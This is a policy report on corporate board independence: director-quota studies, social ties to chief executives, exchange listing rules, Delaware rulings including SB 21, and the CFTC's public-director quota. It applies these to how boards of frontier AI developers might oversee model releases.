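Ahern and Dittmar (2012), in *The Changing of the Boards*, found that share prices fell when the government announced Norway's board gender-quota law and that Tobin's *q* declined in the following years. Boards also became younger and less experienced, which Ahern and Dittmar took as a sign that companies had to appoint less capable directors. Eckbo, Nygaard and Thorburn (2022), in *Valuation Effects of Norway's Board Gender-Quota Law Revisited*, challenged this because Norwegian companies' share prices tend to move together,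 so a few bad days for the whole market can look like many separate reactions to a law. Once they allowed for this, the effect on value was no longer statistically significant. If they are right, qualified women were less scarce than the earlier study suggested, and companies had not been looking for them.

Finding enough independent directors should be less of a problem for AI developers. Five developers with seven-member boards would need only 20 in total for an independent majority on every board. Expertise could be harder to find. Many people who understand frontier AI models work for a developer, own shares in one or receive research money from one, and a strict definition of independence would exclude them. A regulator could loosen the definition, or accept directors with less technical knowledge and give them expert staff. The second option seems better for a board that has to judge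 its own managers' claims, because a company can hire expertise for its directors more easily than it can remove their conflicts of interest.

Companies could also avoid Norway's quota by changing their legal form, because the law covered public limited companies but not most private ones. The number of public limited companies fell sharply, although researchers disagree about how much of the fall the quota caused. AI developers could similarly avoid a rule that applied only to listed companies or to one type of corporation. A rule tied to the training or release of certain AI models would be harder to avoid, since a company would have to stop training or releasing those models to escape it.

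### Public safety and technically complex companies

Company value is a poor measure of a board's effect on people outside the company, and the two sometimes move in opposite directions. Erkens, Hung and Matos (2012), in *Corporate Governance in the 2007–2008 Financial Crisis*, studied 296 financial companies in 30 countries. Those with more independent boards had worse share returns during the crisis, but they also raised more new share capital, which reduced the value of existing shareholders' stakes and made lenders more likely to get their money back.

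The study is correlational, so independent boards may not have caused either result. If they did, shareholders lost money partly because their boards had made the companies safer for others. The same could happen at an AI developer whose board delayed a profitable release until staff had fixed a dangerous flaw. Judged only by the share price, the delay might look like a failure.

Financial success can also mislead. The British companies improved their profits mainly by holding down overheads, and at an AI developer overheads would include the people who test models for dangerous behaviour. A board that dismissed chief executives more readily for poor results would please shareholders, but it might also make executives afraid of a costly delay. Neither possibility means that outside directors would make a developer less safe. The studies don't measure what would settle the question, such as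 whether directors received bad news, whether they stopped anything and whether they were right to do so.

AI developers are also unlikely to provide this kind of evidence. Black and Kim compared dozens of similar companies on either side of a limit, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and serious accidents may be too rare to show up in a short comparison. Regulators would have to rely more on records of individual decisions, including the warnings staff raised, the information that reached the board and the reasons directors gave for going ahead.

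The information-cost result is still worth taking seriously for technically complex companies, despite the problems with the US data. Duchin and colleagues measured how well outsiders could predict earnings, not how well they could judge a product's dangers. Dozens of analysts could follow a frontier AI developer's revenue while its outside directors had no independent way to check a claim that a new model was safe to release. Adding outside directors would then mean more people relying on the same briefing from management. A quota would be more useful if directors also had the right to question technical staff without executives present, and the money to hire outside evaluators who report directly to the board.

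## Studies of directors who pass the test but have ties

The quota studies mostly accepted the label "independent" without checking it. Other economists have looked for ties to the chief executive that formal tests ignore, through directors' careers, schools and clubs, and have studied whether boards with such ties supervise less closely. Almost all of their evidence comes from large US companies and concerns pay, dismissals and share value, not public safety.

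### How many independent directors have ties

Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It pays to have friends*, found that 87% of the boards they studied had an independent majority under the usual definition, which excludes directors with financial or family ties. When they also excluded directors with social ties to the chief executive, the figure fell to 62%, so about two in seven of the boards that met the usual standard lost their independent majority.

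An earlier draft of the paper covers the hundred largest US companies from 1996 to 2005. Hwang and Kim counted six links between a director and the chief executive as social ties: military service, the same university at about the same age, the same home region, the same academic subject, the same industry, and a close connection to the same third person on the board. They classed a director with two links as socially dependent. At Cardinal Health, a drug distributor, ten of the 13 directors in 2000 were independent by the usual definition, but only five were by the stricter one. One of the excluded directors came from the chief executive's home town, had attended the same university and had given the chief executive's son a job.

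Most cases were less obvious than that. Two economics graduates from the American South would count as tied even if they had never met, and close friends would be missed if they shared only one of the six links. Hwang and Kim also lacked a birthplace for a third of the people in their data and an academic subject for about two-fifths, and they counted missing information as no tie. The 62% figure could therefore be too high or too low.

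Fracassi and Tate (2012), in *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance*, looked for places where a director and a chief executive had probably met. They counted the two as connected if they had worked or served on a board together at another company, graduated from the same school within a year of each other, or held active roles in the same club or charity. Their data cover 2,083 US companies from 2000 to 2007. Dates for clubs and charities were often missing, so some pairs linked through them may have been active at different times.

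The two studies define ties differently, but their averages imply similar rates. About 15% of the independent directors in Fracassi and Tate's data had a connection to the chief executive, and the figure in Hwang and Kim's draft works out to about 17%. These rates suggest that the values of *p* in the earlier probability calculation, from 0.70 to 0.95, were reasonable to consider. They are not error rates for the formal test, however, because some directors judge their friends fairly and some friendships leave no record.

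In that calculation, extra seats also helped much less when mistakes occurred together, and ties to the chief executive do seem to cluster on the same boards. In the more connected half of Fracassi and Tate's sample, 30% of directors had such a tie, compared with 1% in the other half. If every director had the same 15% chance of a tie, the averages for boards with eight directors besides the chief executive would be about 24% and 6%. At Citigroup in 2001, 56% of directors had a tie to the chief executive, Sandy Weill.

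Chief executives' influence over appointments probably explains some of this clustering. Fracassi and Tate found that new directors had more ties to the chief executive at companies whose rules protected managers from shareholders. In a draft paper, Hwang and Kim followed 81 new chief executives and found that the share of socially dependent directors fell from 27% to 25% when they arrived, then rose to 28% by their third year. These changes are small but fit the pattern that Hermalin and Weisbach's bargaining model predicts.

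### Whether boards with ties supervise less

Some of the clearest evidence comes from chief executives' pay. In Hwang and Kim's draft, chief executives earned about the same whether or not the board had an independent majority by the usual definition. They earned about $3.3 million a year less where the majority was also free of social ties, compared with an average of $12.8 million.

Hwang and Kim tested whether favouritism explained the extra pay associated with socially tied boards, since a difficult company might need both a better-paid chief executive and a friendlier board. The extra pay went with slightly lower profits over the next three years, which one would not expect if the money had bought unusual talent. The test cannot rule out every other difference between the companies.

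The evidence on dismissal is weaker. According to the published abstract of *It pays to have friends*, boards without social ties to the chief executive link the executive's departure more closely to performance, but in the draft, the difference could easily have arisen by chance. Chief executives with socially tied boards were less likely to leave overall, but that result was also uncertain.

To get closer to cause and effect, Fracassi and Tate studied 967 independent directors who died or reached retirement age while on a board. Unlike most departures, these usually have little to do with the company's performance. 151 of the directors had a connection to the chief executive. After one of them left, the company's market value relative to its assets rose about 7% more than after an unconnected director left.

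Seven per cent is a lot to attribute to one seat on a board of nine, and the estimate is imprecise. Some directors stay past the official retirement age, so the timing of a retirement may depend on how the company is doing. Deaths mostly avoid this problem, but only 17 of the directors who died had a connection. The estimate from deaths alone was similar in size but not statistically significant. Values had also begun to rise in the year before the departures, perhaps because some directors were already ill and less active.

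Mergers show more directly what weak supervision might look like, because the chief executive usually proposes them and the board must approve them. Companies with more connected directors made more acquisitions, and their bids lost shareholders $473 million on average, $354 million more than other companies' bids. A decision to release a new AI model could work similarly, with managers arguing for it and directors deciding whether to object. But share prices react to a merger within days, while the harm from a dangerous release might take much longer to appear.

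Some directors are tied to a company through a third party, such as a charity. *Affiliated Corporate Donations and Director Independence* examines companies' gifts to charities linked to their independent directors. Chief executives received more excess pay when the gifts went to charities linked to members of the committee that set their pay. The gifts may not be the cause, because companies that give generously may differ from others in ways that also affect pay.

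### Directors who already agree with management

A director can be sympathetic to management without any personal connection. This is hard to study because researchers rarely know what directors thought of a company before they joined its board. *Hiring Cheerleaders* (Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy, 2012) avoids this problem by studying stock analysts who later became independent directors of companies they had covered. These analysts had published their opinions, which could be compared with those of other analysts.

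Analysts who later became directors rated stocks "buy" or "strong buy" in 82.0% of their recommendations, compared with 56.9% for other analysts. The future directors were also worse analysts than their peers, which makes it less likely that companies chose them for their skill and that their optimism was incidental.

Part of the gap has an innocent explanation. An analyst who admires a company is more likely to accept a seat on its board, and no one expects a company to recruit only its critics. Former analysts are also a small and unusual group of directors. But a company can get a sympathetic director without paying or befriending anyone if it can choose from people whose views are already public. An AI developer could do this by reading what candidates have written about the risks of AI.

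### Directors who joined under the current chief executive

Coles and colleagues used only the dates when people took office, so they did not have to detect friendships or opinions. They linked "co-opted" directors, who joined after the chief executive, to weak supervision. When the share of co-opted directors was one standard deviation higher, the link between poor results and the chief executive's dismissal was about two-thirds weaker. The share of directors formally classed as independent explained very little of the variation in dismissal, pay or investment.

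The measure could simply reflect how long the chief executive has been in charge. A chief executive who has lasted ten years will have seen most of the board change, and may have lasted because they are good at the job. Coles and his co-authors therefore removed the part of co-option that the chief executive's tenure could predict, and found similar results.

They also used the 2002 exchange rules on independent majorities. Companies that fell short appointed new independent directors, who necessarily joined after the current chief executive. For example, if a new chief executive inherits a board with three independent directors out of eight and replaces two insiders with independent directors to comply, the independent share rises to five-eighths, but still only three independent directors predate the chief executive. The results mostly held up in this comparison, although Atanasov and Black's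 objections to experiments based on the same reforms apply here too.

A quota can therefore increase both the number of independent directors and the number who joined under the current chief executive. This may help explain why the quota studies found mixed effects.

Co-option may also matter to people outside the company. Later research links it to corporate misconduct, and finds more environmental and workplace violations than other kinds. These violations are more relevant to public safety than executive pay is, although regulators already know how to recognise most of the harms.

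The measure has limits as a basis for a rule. It can't distinguish a deferential board from an assertive one at a company whose founder is still chief executive, because almost every other director joined under that person. Directors who joined before the chief executive may also have close ties to them. UNSW BusinessThink's *Boardroom connections* points out that directors have long recommended people they know personally for the chief executive's job. A director who brought in a friend as chief executive would count as one of the stronger monitors under this measure.

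### Independent directors whose loss lowers the share price

The independent label still has some value. Nguyen and Nielsen (2010) examined sudden deaths of directors at US companies from 1994 to 2007 and found that share prices fell by an average of 0.85% after an independent director died. Investors may have been reacting to the loss of a capable person rather than the loss of independence, but Nguyen and Nielsen still found some value in independence itself after accounting for each director's individual abilities.

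Fogel, Ma and Morck (2021) found that an independent director's value to shareholders depended on how central the director was in the wider network of business contacts. Share values fell when the most central independent directors died suddenly, but not when other independent directors did. Companies with well-connected independent directors also tended to make fewer bad mergers and manipulate earnings less. These directors may hear more from outside the company, and a chief executive may find them harder to ignore.

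These results seem to conflict with Fracassi and Tate's finding that companies gained value when connected directors left, but Fracassi and Tate counted ties to the company's own chief executive, while Fogel et al. measured contacts across business as a whole. A director with many outside contacts can probably find another board seat, and so has less to lose by objecting. But a director whose contacts are all in the AI industry may still not be independent of it.

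### When ties help

In Adams and Ferreira's model, some friendly directors can help a board because the chief executive may tell them more. *Network connections within committees and board governance effectiveness* (2021) describes the same trade-off in research on actual boards, where ties to the chief executive improve a board's advice but weaken its supervision.

Schmidt (2015) found that investors reacted better to merger bids from companies whose boards had social ties to the chief executive when the board's advice was likely to be valuable, and worse when supervision was needed more. A ban on all social ties would therefore deprive some companies of useful advice. This is a good argument for having a few directors who know the chief executive well, but not for counting them towards an independent majority.

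Kim and Lu (2016), in *Are Executive Suite Independence and Board Independence Interrelated?*, found that when regulation made boards more independent, chief executives became more closely connected to their senior executives, partly because they appointed people they already knew. This did not happen at companies that added independent directors with social ties to the chief executive, so ties to directors and ties to senior executives seem to be substitutes.

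Closer ties among executives were associated with better performance at companies that outsiders found hard to understand, so shareholders may benefit from them. It is more worrying that, if the heads of research and security are the chief executive's friends, directors have fewer people inside the company who might tell them what the chief executive would rather keep quiet.

A director's own ties to those executives could have the opposite effect. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Directors’ Ties to Non-CEO Executives* (2019) suggests that such ties may help a director ask better questions and learn informally how well the chief executive is doing. It also gives the opposing argument, that an entrenched chief executive can appoint directors who are friendly with the existing executives. A strict rule against ties to anyone at the company would remove both possibilities. A holistic test could at least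 include whether the executive with ties to the director is likely to speak freely.

### Which ties a test can find

The table sorts the ties in these studies by how well each kind of test could deal with them.

| Tie | Bright-line test | Holistic test |
|---|---|---|
| Recent job at the company, or large payments from it | Yes | Yes |
| Company gifts to a director's charity | Yes, if the list includes them | Yes |
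| Past work or board service with the chief executive elsewhere | Yes, if the list includes it | Yes |
| Same university, region or subject | Yes, but it would exclude many strangers | Only as a reason to ask more |
| Close friendship | No, unless it leaves a record | Yes, if someone discloses it |
| Appointment under the current chief executive | Yes, but it would exclude every new director | Seldom enough to disqualify |
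| Shared outlook | No | Rarely |
| Gratitude for the seat | No | Rarely |

Regulators could improve many bright-line tests by adding donations and shared careers, which leave records outsiders can check. Adding background links such as a shared university would be riskier, especially in a small field like AI research.

Friendship takes more judgement to assess, which is why courts have sometimes considered it when shareholders sue. An outside certifier would find this less awkward than the board, which has to ask a colleague about a private relationship and then perhaps say publicly that the colleague cannot be objective about the chief executive.

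Neither type of test is likely to detect a shared outlook or gratitude for the seat. A director may sincerely believe that management is right, and disqualifying people for their opinions would give whoever applied the test great power over the board. Nearly everyone is also somewhat grateful for a well-paid and prestigious position. It is more practical to change who selects directors, so that management cannot search for people who agree with it and new directors do not owe their seats to the chief executive.

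A nominating committee of independent directors may not be enough to keep directors with ties to the chief executive off the board. The US exchanges tightened their rules on nominations after 2002, yet Fracassi and Tate found no significant fall in the share of such directors or in companies' tendency to appoint them. Committee members may themselves have joined the board under the chief executive, who can still suggest candidates and object to others.

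It is also hard to find out who first suggested a director. *Searching For Directors* (Ferri, Ou and Wang, 2023) used a 2003 US rule that requires companies to disclose who recommended new independent directors. Where companies did so, search firms had recommended 44% of the directors, current independent directors 30%, and the chief executive or another executive 20%. But the information was missing for 74% of the new directors, so executives are on record as the source for only about 5% of all the appointments, and the true figure could be far higher. A regulator that wanted to keep management out of selection would have to verify who recommended each candidate, or have someone outside the company choose the candidates.

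## Listing rules and court rulings on who is independent

US stock exchanges give listed companies a short list of ties that disqualify a director from counting as independent, and let the board judge any other ties. Delaware judges can weigh any tie a director has, but only after a shareholder sues. In 2025 Delaware's legislature passed a law that gives weight in court to a board's finding that a director is independent under the exchange rules.

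### What NYSE and Nasdaq require

NYSE and Nasdaq both require most of the companies they list to have a majority of independent directors. To qualify as independent, a director must first have none of the ties on the exchange's list. The table gives the main ones, most of which also cover the director's immediate family.

| Tie | NYSE | Nasdaq |
|---|---|---|
| Job at the company | Now or in the past three years | Now or in the past three years |
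| Pay from the company, apart from director's fees | Over $120,000 in any 12 months of the past three years | Over $120,000 in any 12 months of the past three years |
| Business with the director's own firm | Director works there, and yearly payments either way exceeded $1 million or 2% of that firm's revenue, whichever is greater, in any of the past three years | Director is a partner, controlling shareholder or executive there, and payments exceeded $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue, whichever is greater, this year or in the past three |
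| The company's outside auditor | Works there now, or worked on the company's audit in the past three years | Partner there now, or worked on the company's audit in the past three years |
| Executives who set each other's pay | Director was an executive elsewhere in the past three years while one of the company's executives sat on that firm's compensation committee | Much the same |

The limits on business dealings can be very high when the other firm is large. If an AI developer buys computing power from a supplier with revenue of $300 billion a year, it could pay the supplier $6 billion a year before a supplier employee on the developer's board failed NYSE's test. Under Nasdaq's rule, the limit for a supplier executive would be $15 billion. The percentage measures how much the supplier as a whole depends on the developer, but a director who ran the division making those sales might depend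 on them heavily.

The exchanges also differ on charities. Nasdaq includes donations in the calculation, while NYSE excludes them but requires a company to disclose large ones if an independent director is an executive of the charity.

After checking the list, the board must still find that the director has no material relationship with the company or, under Nasdaq's rule, no relationship that would interfere with independent judgement. According to NYSE's commentary, no list can anticipate every conflict, so boards should consider all the relevant facts, including banking, consulting, charitable and family relationships. The director's own colleagues apply this holistic test.

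Members of the audit committee face stricter rules. The committee needs at least three directors, all independent. A federal rule bars them from taking any consulting or advisory fee from the company, even one within the $120,000 allowed for other independent directors. They also cannot be affiliates of the company, which excludes anyone who controls it. An investor's partner could therefore count towards the board's independent majority but be barred from the audit committee if the investor had control. The committee must give employees a confidential way to report doubts about the accounts, but the exchanges do not require one for doubts about product safety.

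On NYSE, a controlled company, in which one holder has more than half the votes, needs neither an independent majority on its board nor the independent nominating and compensation committees required of other companies. It must disclose that it is using the exemption and keep a fully independent audit committee of at least three directors, so a board of 12 could have nine who are not independent. If the controlling holder's share of the votes falls to half or less, the company has a year to reach an independent majority. An AI developer whose founder held most of the votes could use this exemption if it listed its shares.

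### How Delaware courts judge a director

A shareholder who thinks an executive has harmed a Delaware company usually cannot simply sue the executive, because the claim belongs to the company and the board decides whether to bring it. The shareholder must either ask the board to act or show that asking would be futile. Under the test in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Ayers v. Foley* (2026), asking is futile if at least half the directors gained personally from the alleged wrong, face a serious risk of liability for it, or lack independence from someone who gained from it or faces that risk. Judges normally decide this from the complaint and the documents it relies on, before anyone testifies.

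In the Oracle case of 2003, two directors had to prove their independence. Shareholders had accused several of the software company's directors and officers, including its chief executive, Larry Ellison, of insider trading. The board asked the two, who were newer directors and professors at Stanford, to investigate and decide whether the company should pursue the claims. They recommended dropping the case.

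The Delaware Court of Chancery then looked at the professors' links to the people they had investigated. One of the accused was another Stanford professor, who had taught one of the investigators as a doctoral student. Another had given heavily to the university, and Ellison had donated and had considered giving much more. Neither investigator depended on any of the accused for a living, but the judge thought that people can find it hard to accuse a colleague or a benefactor of serious wrongdoing even when they have no money at stake. According to a summary by the law firm Willkie (2003), the investigators' social and institutional ties kept them from proving their independence.

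The insider-trading claims still failed in 2004, when the same court ruled for the defendants. The professors may well have been right, but shareholders had no good reason to trust their conclusion.

A year after the Oracle ruling, the Delaware Supreme Court gave friendship less weight in *Beam v. Stewart* (2004). A shareholder of Martha Stewart's media company wanted to sue her over the alleged illegal sale of shares in ImClone, a drug company, and over her handling of the publicity that followed. The complaint described friendships between Stewart and outside directors, one of whom had attended the same wedding reception as her. The court dismissed the claim, holding that a friendship or outside business relationship does not by itself undermine a director's independence unless it is strong enough to produce bias. The shareholder had to show that a director would be more willing to risk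 their own reputation than their relationship with Stewart.

The outcome differed from Oracle partly because Oracle's investigators had to prove their independence, while Stewart's directors were presumed independent. The shareholder had also not used her right to inspect company records before suing, so she had few facts to offer. Delaware Litigation (2005) points out that Stewart's 94% of the votes made no difference. If voting control were enough to disprove independence, no director of a controlled company could ever qualify as independent. But a director whom one person can remove at any time has a reason to defer to that person.

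A close friendship can call a director's independence into question, as in *Sandys v. Pincus* (2016). Mark Pincus, who founded and controlled the online games company Zynga, sold shares in 2012 after the board exempted him and others from a temporary ban on sales. The price then fell sharply. One director and her husband co-owned a private plane with Pincus. The Delaware Supreme Court thought that sharing such an expensive asset, which requires regular planning, suggested an unusually close friendship.

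The court also doubted the independence of two partners in a venture capital firm, although Resnick's *The Independence Illusion* presents the shared plane as the one fact that decided the case. The partners' firm had invested in Zynga and in a company that Pincus's wife co-founded. Zynga's board had not classed either partner as independent under Nasdaq's rules, and the court gave this considerable weight. The two partners, the director who shared the plane, and two directors who had sold shares made up five of the nine directors.

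The case that most directly involves public safety is *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had to recall all its products in 2015 after a listeria outbreak killed three people. A shareholder sued the chief executive, Paul Kruse, and the board. One director, W. J. Rankin, had started at the company as an assistant to Kruse's father and risen to chief financial officer. The Kruse family later helped raise money for a college building named after Rankin.

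The lower court still thought Rankin could judge Kruse fairly, partly because Rankin had once voted against him on whether one person should be both chair and chief executive. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed, because a director who is willing to oppose a friend on board structure may not be willing to sue him. Rankin had retired in 2014, so under a three-year look-back his job would have stopped counting in 2017, the year the shareholder sued, though his gratitude to the family could last much longer.

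The court also let a claim proceed that the directors had made no real effort to oversee food safety. The board had no food safety committee and no regular process for managers to report on the subject, and its minutes showed no discussion of contamination that managers already knew about. This part of the ruling may matter more for an AI developer than the part about Rankin, because directors with no ties to management can still fail to hear about a danger if nobody has to report it.

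### What courts catch, and at what cost

The exchanges' lists do not include ties such as a shared plane, a named building or a former teacher. Courts can consider these, and can also consider together ties that look weak individually. In the Sanchez case of 2015, a director had been friends with a company's chairman for 50 years and also had financial ties to him. Resnick notes that the Delaware Supreme Court faulted the lower court for looking at each tie separately.

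The drawback of this approach is uncertainty about who is independent. After Sanchez, a close friendship could disqualify a director but a "thin social-circle friendship" could not. Directors & Boards' *Director independence after Zynga* observes that the court gave little guidance on telling the two apart. Resnick contrasts these rulings with a later case about Block, the payments company. Its board paid $300 million for Tidal, a struggling music service owned by the rapper Jay-Z, a friend of Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey. The judge called the purchase a terrible business decision but dismissed the suit.

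Resnick concludes that judges are simply using their discretion. This goes a bit too far, because the director in Sanchez had money at stake as well as a friendship. But a company's lawyers could not have known before 2016 that a shared plane would help decide a case.

Rulings also come late. The Zynga decision came four years after the share sales and the Blue Bell decision four years after the outbreak, and each only let the case continue. A developer deciding whether to release a dangerous model would get no ruling in time, though fear of a later lawsuit might make its directors more careful. Shareholders bring these suits over harm to the company, so people who became ill from Blue Bell's ice cream would have needed a different kind of claim.

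A court can only weigh a director's ties if someone has found them, and shareholders learn about many of them from company records, from the press or by chance.

### SB 21 and the new presumption

Delaware courts had long presumed that directors were independent, but judges decided for themselves how much weight to give a finding of independence under exchange rules. Delaware changed this with Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), which the governor signed in March 2025.

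A court must now presume that a director is disinterested if the company is listed, the director is not a party to the transaction and the board has found that the director meets the exchange's independence criteria. If the company is dealing with a controlling shareholder, the board has to apply those criteria as if the shareholder were the company, so someone who had worked for the shareholder two years earlier would not get the presumption. But according to Skadden's *New Day, New Rules* (2026), a director can get it even if a person with a stake in the deal put them on the board.

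To overcome the presumption, a shareholder needs "substantial and particularized facts" showing that the director has a material interest in the transaction or a material relationship with someone who does. The statute defines a material relationship as a family, financial, professional or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair the director's objectivity, so friendship can still count.

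SB 21 also gave more legal weight to approval by independent directors. Under a 2024 ruling, courts closely reviewed a deal with a controlling shareholder unless both an independent committee and a majority of the other shareholders approved it. Now either approval is enough to avoid that review, unless the deal takes the company private. The board must find every committee member disinterested, but the committee's approval can still count if a court later disagrees about one of them. If a committee of three unanimously approves a deal and a judge decides that one member was too close to the controller, the other two votes are enough.

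Thomas Rutledge, a shareholder of the power company Clearway Energy, challenged the law over a deal of this kind. Clearway had bought assets linked to an Idaho wind project from its majority shareholder for $117 million, which Rutledge said was too much. A committee had approved the purchase without a shareholder vote. The Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) recorded that Clearway's board had found the committee's members independent under NYSE's standards. Rutledge said most of the directors on that board had conflicts themselves.

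On 27 February 2026, all five justices of the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the law in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC*. Rutledge had argued that the law unconstitutionally took away the Court of Chancery's power to grant remedies. The justices held that the court still hears these claims and that the legislature may change the standards for deciding them. They also allowed the law to cover deals made before its passage, except those already challenged in court by 17 February 2025. They did not decide whether the law was wise or whether Clearway's committee was independent.

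*Ayers v. Foley*, decided in June 2026, was the first case to interpret the presumption. Fidelity National Financial, a title insurer, had given its founder and chairman, William Foley, shares worth $50 million. A shareholder had to cast doubt on six of the 11 directors, and challenged Foley and five others. Three of those five had invested with Foley in the company that owns the Vegas Golden Knights, an ice hockey team, and sat on the boards of other companies linked to him. The shareholder argued that owning part of a sports team together was even more exclusive than sharing a plane.

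The court was not persuaded, because the three directors held small stakes and the complaint did not explain how the investments gave Foley any power over them. Under the new law, the judge wrote, trivial ties do not become substantial just because there are many of them. But she also relied on older rulings, including *Beam v. Stewart*, and found that the argument about the sports team would have failed under the previous standard too. The case therefore shows how the presumption works but not how many suits it will stop. A separate claim over the directors' own pay survived because directors who set their own pay are parties to the decision and cannot use the presumption.

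### The arguments for and against SB 21

Supporters say the statute mostly clarifies existing law. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Enacts Sweeping Corporate Law Amendments* describes it as turning Delaware's existing presumption into a clear burden of pleading and proof. Companies can now choose a committee with more confidence that its approval will hold up, which addresses the complaint that the older cases were hard to predict. Potter Anderson, the law firm that represented the state in Rutledge's case, says officials also wanted to stop companies from moving elsewhere and to protect the fees they pay Delaware. Those aims are understandable for a state government but have little to do with whether directors are independent.

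The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, opposed the presumption. In a letter to the governor, quoted in Barton's *Delaware law changes parameters for transactions* (2025), it said that findings of independence under exchange rules generally rest on what directors voluntarily disclose in questionnaires, and so can miss conflicts. SB 21 also limited the company records that shareholders can inspect. They can still ask for the questionnaires, but these won't show a friendship that a director left out.

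The exchanges also wrote the tests for a different purpose, which was to help thousands of companies count a majority of independent directors. The tests mainly concern ties to the company, while lawsuits often depend on a director's tie to one person. This makes the critics' case fairly strong, although a shareholder who finds good evidence of such a tie can still use it in court.

### One director under three tests

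Suppose an outside director of a listed AI developer has been friends with its chief executive for 25 years. They own a vineyard together, which does no business with the developer, and the developer pays her nothing except director's fees. The board awards the chief executive a large block of shares, and a shareholder wants to challenge the award.

She has none of the disqualifying relationships on either exchange's list, barring an unusual fact such as the chief executive sitting on a committee that sets her pay at the vineyard. The board must still consider her other relationships. But NYSE's test refers to a material relationship with the listed company, and her tie is to its chief executive, so a board that wanted to call her independent probably could.

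Under the older case law, her independence depends on the vineyard. If it is a hobby and she is wealthy, *Beam v. Stewart* suggests she would count as independent. If it provides most of her income and the chief executive could force its sale, a court would probably doubt her independence, as in *Sanchez*. But if the board asked her to investigate the chief executive, she would have to prove her own independence, as the Stanford professors had to, and might fail even if the vineyard were only a hobby.

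Under SB 21, the board's finding gives her the stronger presumption. The shareholder would need specific facts about what she earns from the vineyard, the terms of the partnership and the chief executive's power over it. The shareholder could still win by proving that her livelihood depended on him. But a private vineyard does not publish its accounts, so the shareholder might never get that proof.

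If the developer were not listed, the new presumption would not apply, so her independence would be easier to challenge in court. Listing would normally subject the developer to the exchange's quota, but it would also give directors like her more protection from such challenges.

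## The public-director quota at US derivatives exchanges

The listing rules and court cases above mainly protect shareholders. The board quota in US derivatives regulation is instead meant to give the public a voice inside companies that both profit from a market and police it. The quota reserves 35% of an exchange's board seats for public directors, who must have no material relationship with the exchange. It has never been strictly compulsory, although the regulator has twice proposed making it so.

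### A business that polices its own market

A futures contract fixes a price today for something that will change hands later. A farmer can use one to lock in a price for wheat before the harvest. Futures prices also influence what many other businesses pay for food and energy, so manipulating the market can harm people who have never traded in it. US law gives each exchange primary responsibility for policing its own market, which includes watching for manipulation, auditing its members (the firms and traders with the right to trade there) and punishing those who break its rules. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a federal agency, supervises the exchanges.

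Members once owned almost all of these exchanges, and the usual worry was that they would be too lenient with one another. The exchanges then began to turn into ordinary for-profit companies, starting with the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) in 2002. By early 2007, listed companies owned the four largest.

The CFTC (2006) reported that people in the industry feared this change might lead an exchange to spend too little on surveillance to please investors, or to overlook misconduct by traders who brought in a lot of business. They also feared that an exchange might treat competitors harshly, since some of the brokers that exchanges regulated had set up their own exchanges. The exchanges answered that customers choose markets they can trust, so policing misconduct well is good for business. This argument is reasonable for misconduct that customers can see, but weaker when the harm falls on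 outsiders or takes years to appear.

A frontier AI developer is in a similar position when it both sells a model and decides whether the model is safe enough to sell. The comparison is imperfect because an exchange mostly polices other firms, while a developer judges its own product. A federal agency also regularly inspects the exchanges' work.

### Core Principle 15 and the safe harbour

In 2000 Congress replaced many of the detailed rules for futures exchanges with core principles, which were short statements of what an exchange must achieve. Core Principle 15 required each exchange to make and enforce rules that "minimize conflicts of interest" in its decisions, and to have a process for resolving such conflicts. It did not mention directors. An earlier rule had required 20% of an exchange's directors to come from outside its membership, but most exchanges no longer had to follow it.

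A principle this broad leaves an exchange unsure whether it has done enough. The CFTC can reduce the uncertainty by publishing "acceptable practices", which work as a safe harbour, a way of complying that the regulator accepts in advance. An exchange that adopts every part of the safe harbour doesn't have to argue that its approach is adequate. An exchange may choose another approach, but then it has to persuade the CFTC that it works.

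In Kaplow's terms, Core Principle 15 is a standard and the safe harbour is an optional rule. Together they give small or unusual exchanges some freedom and give every other exchange a precise way to comply. Several exchanges doubted that they would have this freedom in practice, and one critic argued that once the CFTC had chosen a number, no exchange could prove compliance without meeting it. The CFTC replied that exchanges could still use other methods, but would have to show how they protected decisions on matters such as the surveillance budget, investigations and regulatory staff pay.

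### The 2006 proposal for half the board

The CFTC began reviewing how exchanges regulated themselves in May 2003. It interviewed more than 100 people, asked twice for written comments and held a public hearing. In July 2006 it proposed a safe harbour in which at least half the directors would be public. The same share would apply to any executive committee, a small group that can act for the whole board.

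The CFTC argued that making half the directors public was a fair balance for a board with both commercial and regulatory duties, because it would bring in outsiders while leaving room for managers and members who understood the market. In its proposal, the agency also cited NYSE's existing rule that listed companies have a majority of independent directors.

NYSE's definition of independence did not suit this purpose, however, because it concerned independence from management. CME's parent company presumed that a floor trader, or an employee of a firm that traded on its exchange, was independent if they met NYSE's other tests. Such a director might challenge the chief executive and still prefer weak supervision of traders. The CFTC therefore used the word "public" and wrote a separate definition that excluded exchange members.

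Frederick Hatfield, one of the agency's commissioners, questioned whether the board quota was necessary. The proposal also included an oversight committee made up entirely of public directors, and he thought this committee, together with fairer disciplinary panels, might well be enough. He asked whether the quota addressed an existing problem and whether any evidence showed that it would add to the protection the committee gave. He also noted that seven of CME's 20 directors, or 35%, were already independent and from outside the industry.

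### Why 50% became 35%

The CFTC received 34 comment letters. The Futures Industry Association, a trade group, and five large brokers supported the 50% quota. Brokers had reason to want a check on the exchanges, which regulated and sometimes competed with them. Most of the exchanges that commented opposed the quota, as did several farm and commodity groups.

Opponents said that an exchange would have to expand its board to an unmanageable size or remove directors who represented farmers, traders and other users. They doubted that enough qualified outsiders existed, especially for small exchanges. Some thought that directors who knew little about futures would make poor decisions or defer to the insiders. This last objection resembles the problem in Adams and Ferreira's model, where a board can be independent but poorly informed.

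In February 2007 the CFTC cut the quota to 35% and kept the rest of the proposal largely intact. *Conflicts of Interest in Self-Regulation and Self-Regulatory Organizations (“SROs”)* (2007), published in the Federal Register, gives mostly practical reasons. At 35%, exchanges would have more room for commercial users, members and investors without enlarging their boards. Recruiting would also be easier, which mattered most to small and new exchanges. Public directors would still hold more than a third of the seats and could draw on more industry expertise from their colleagues.

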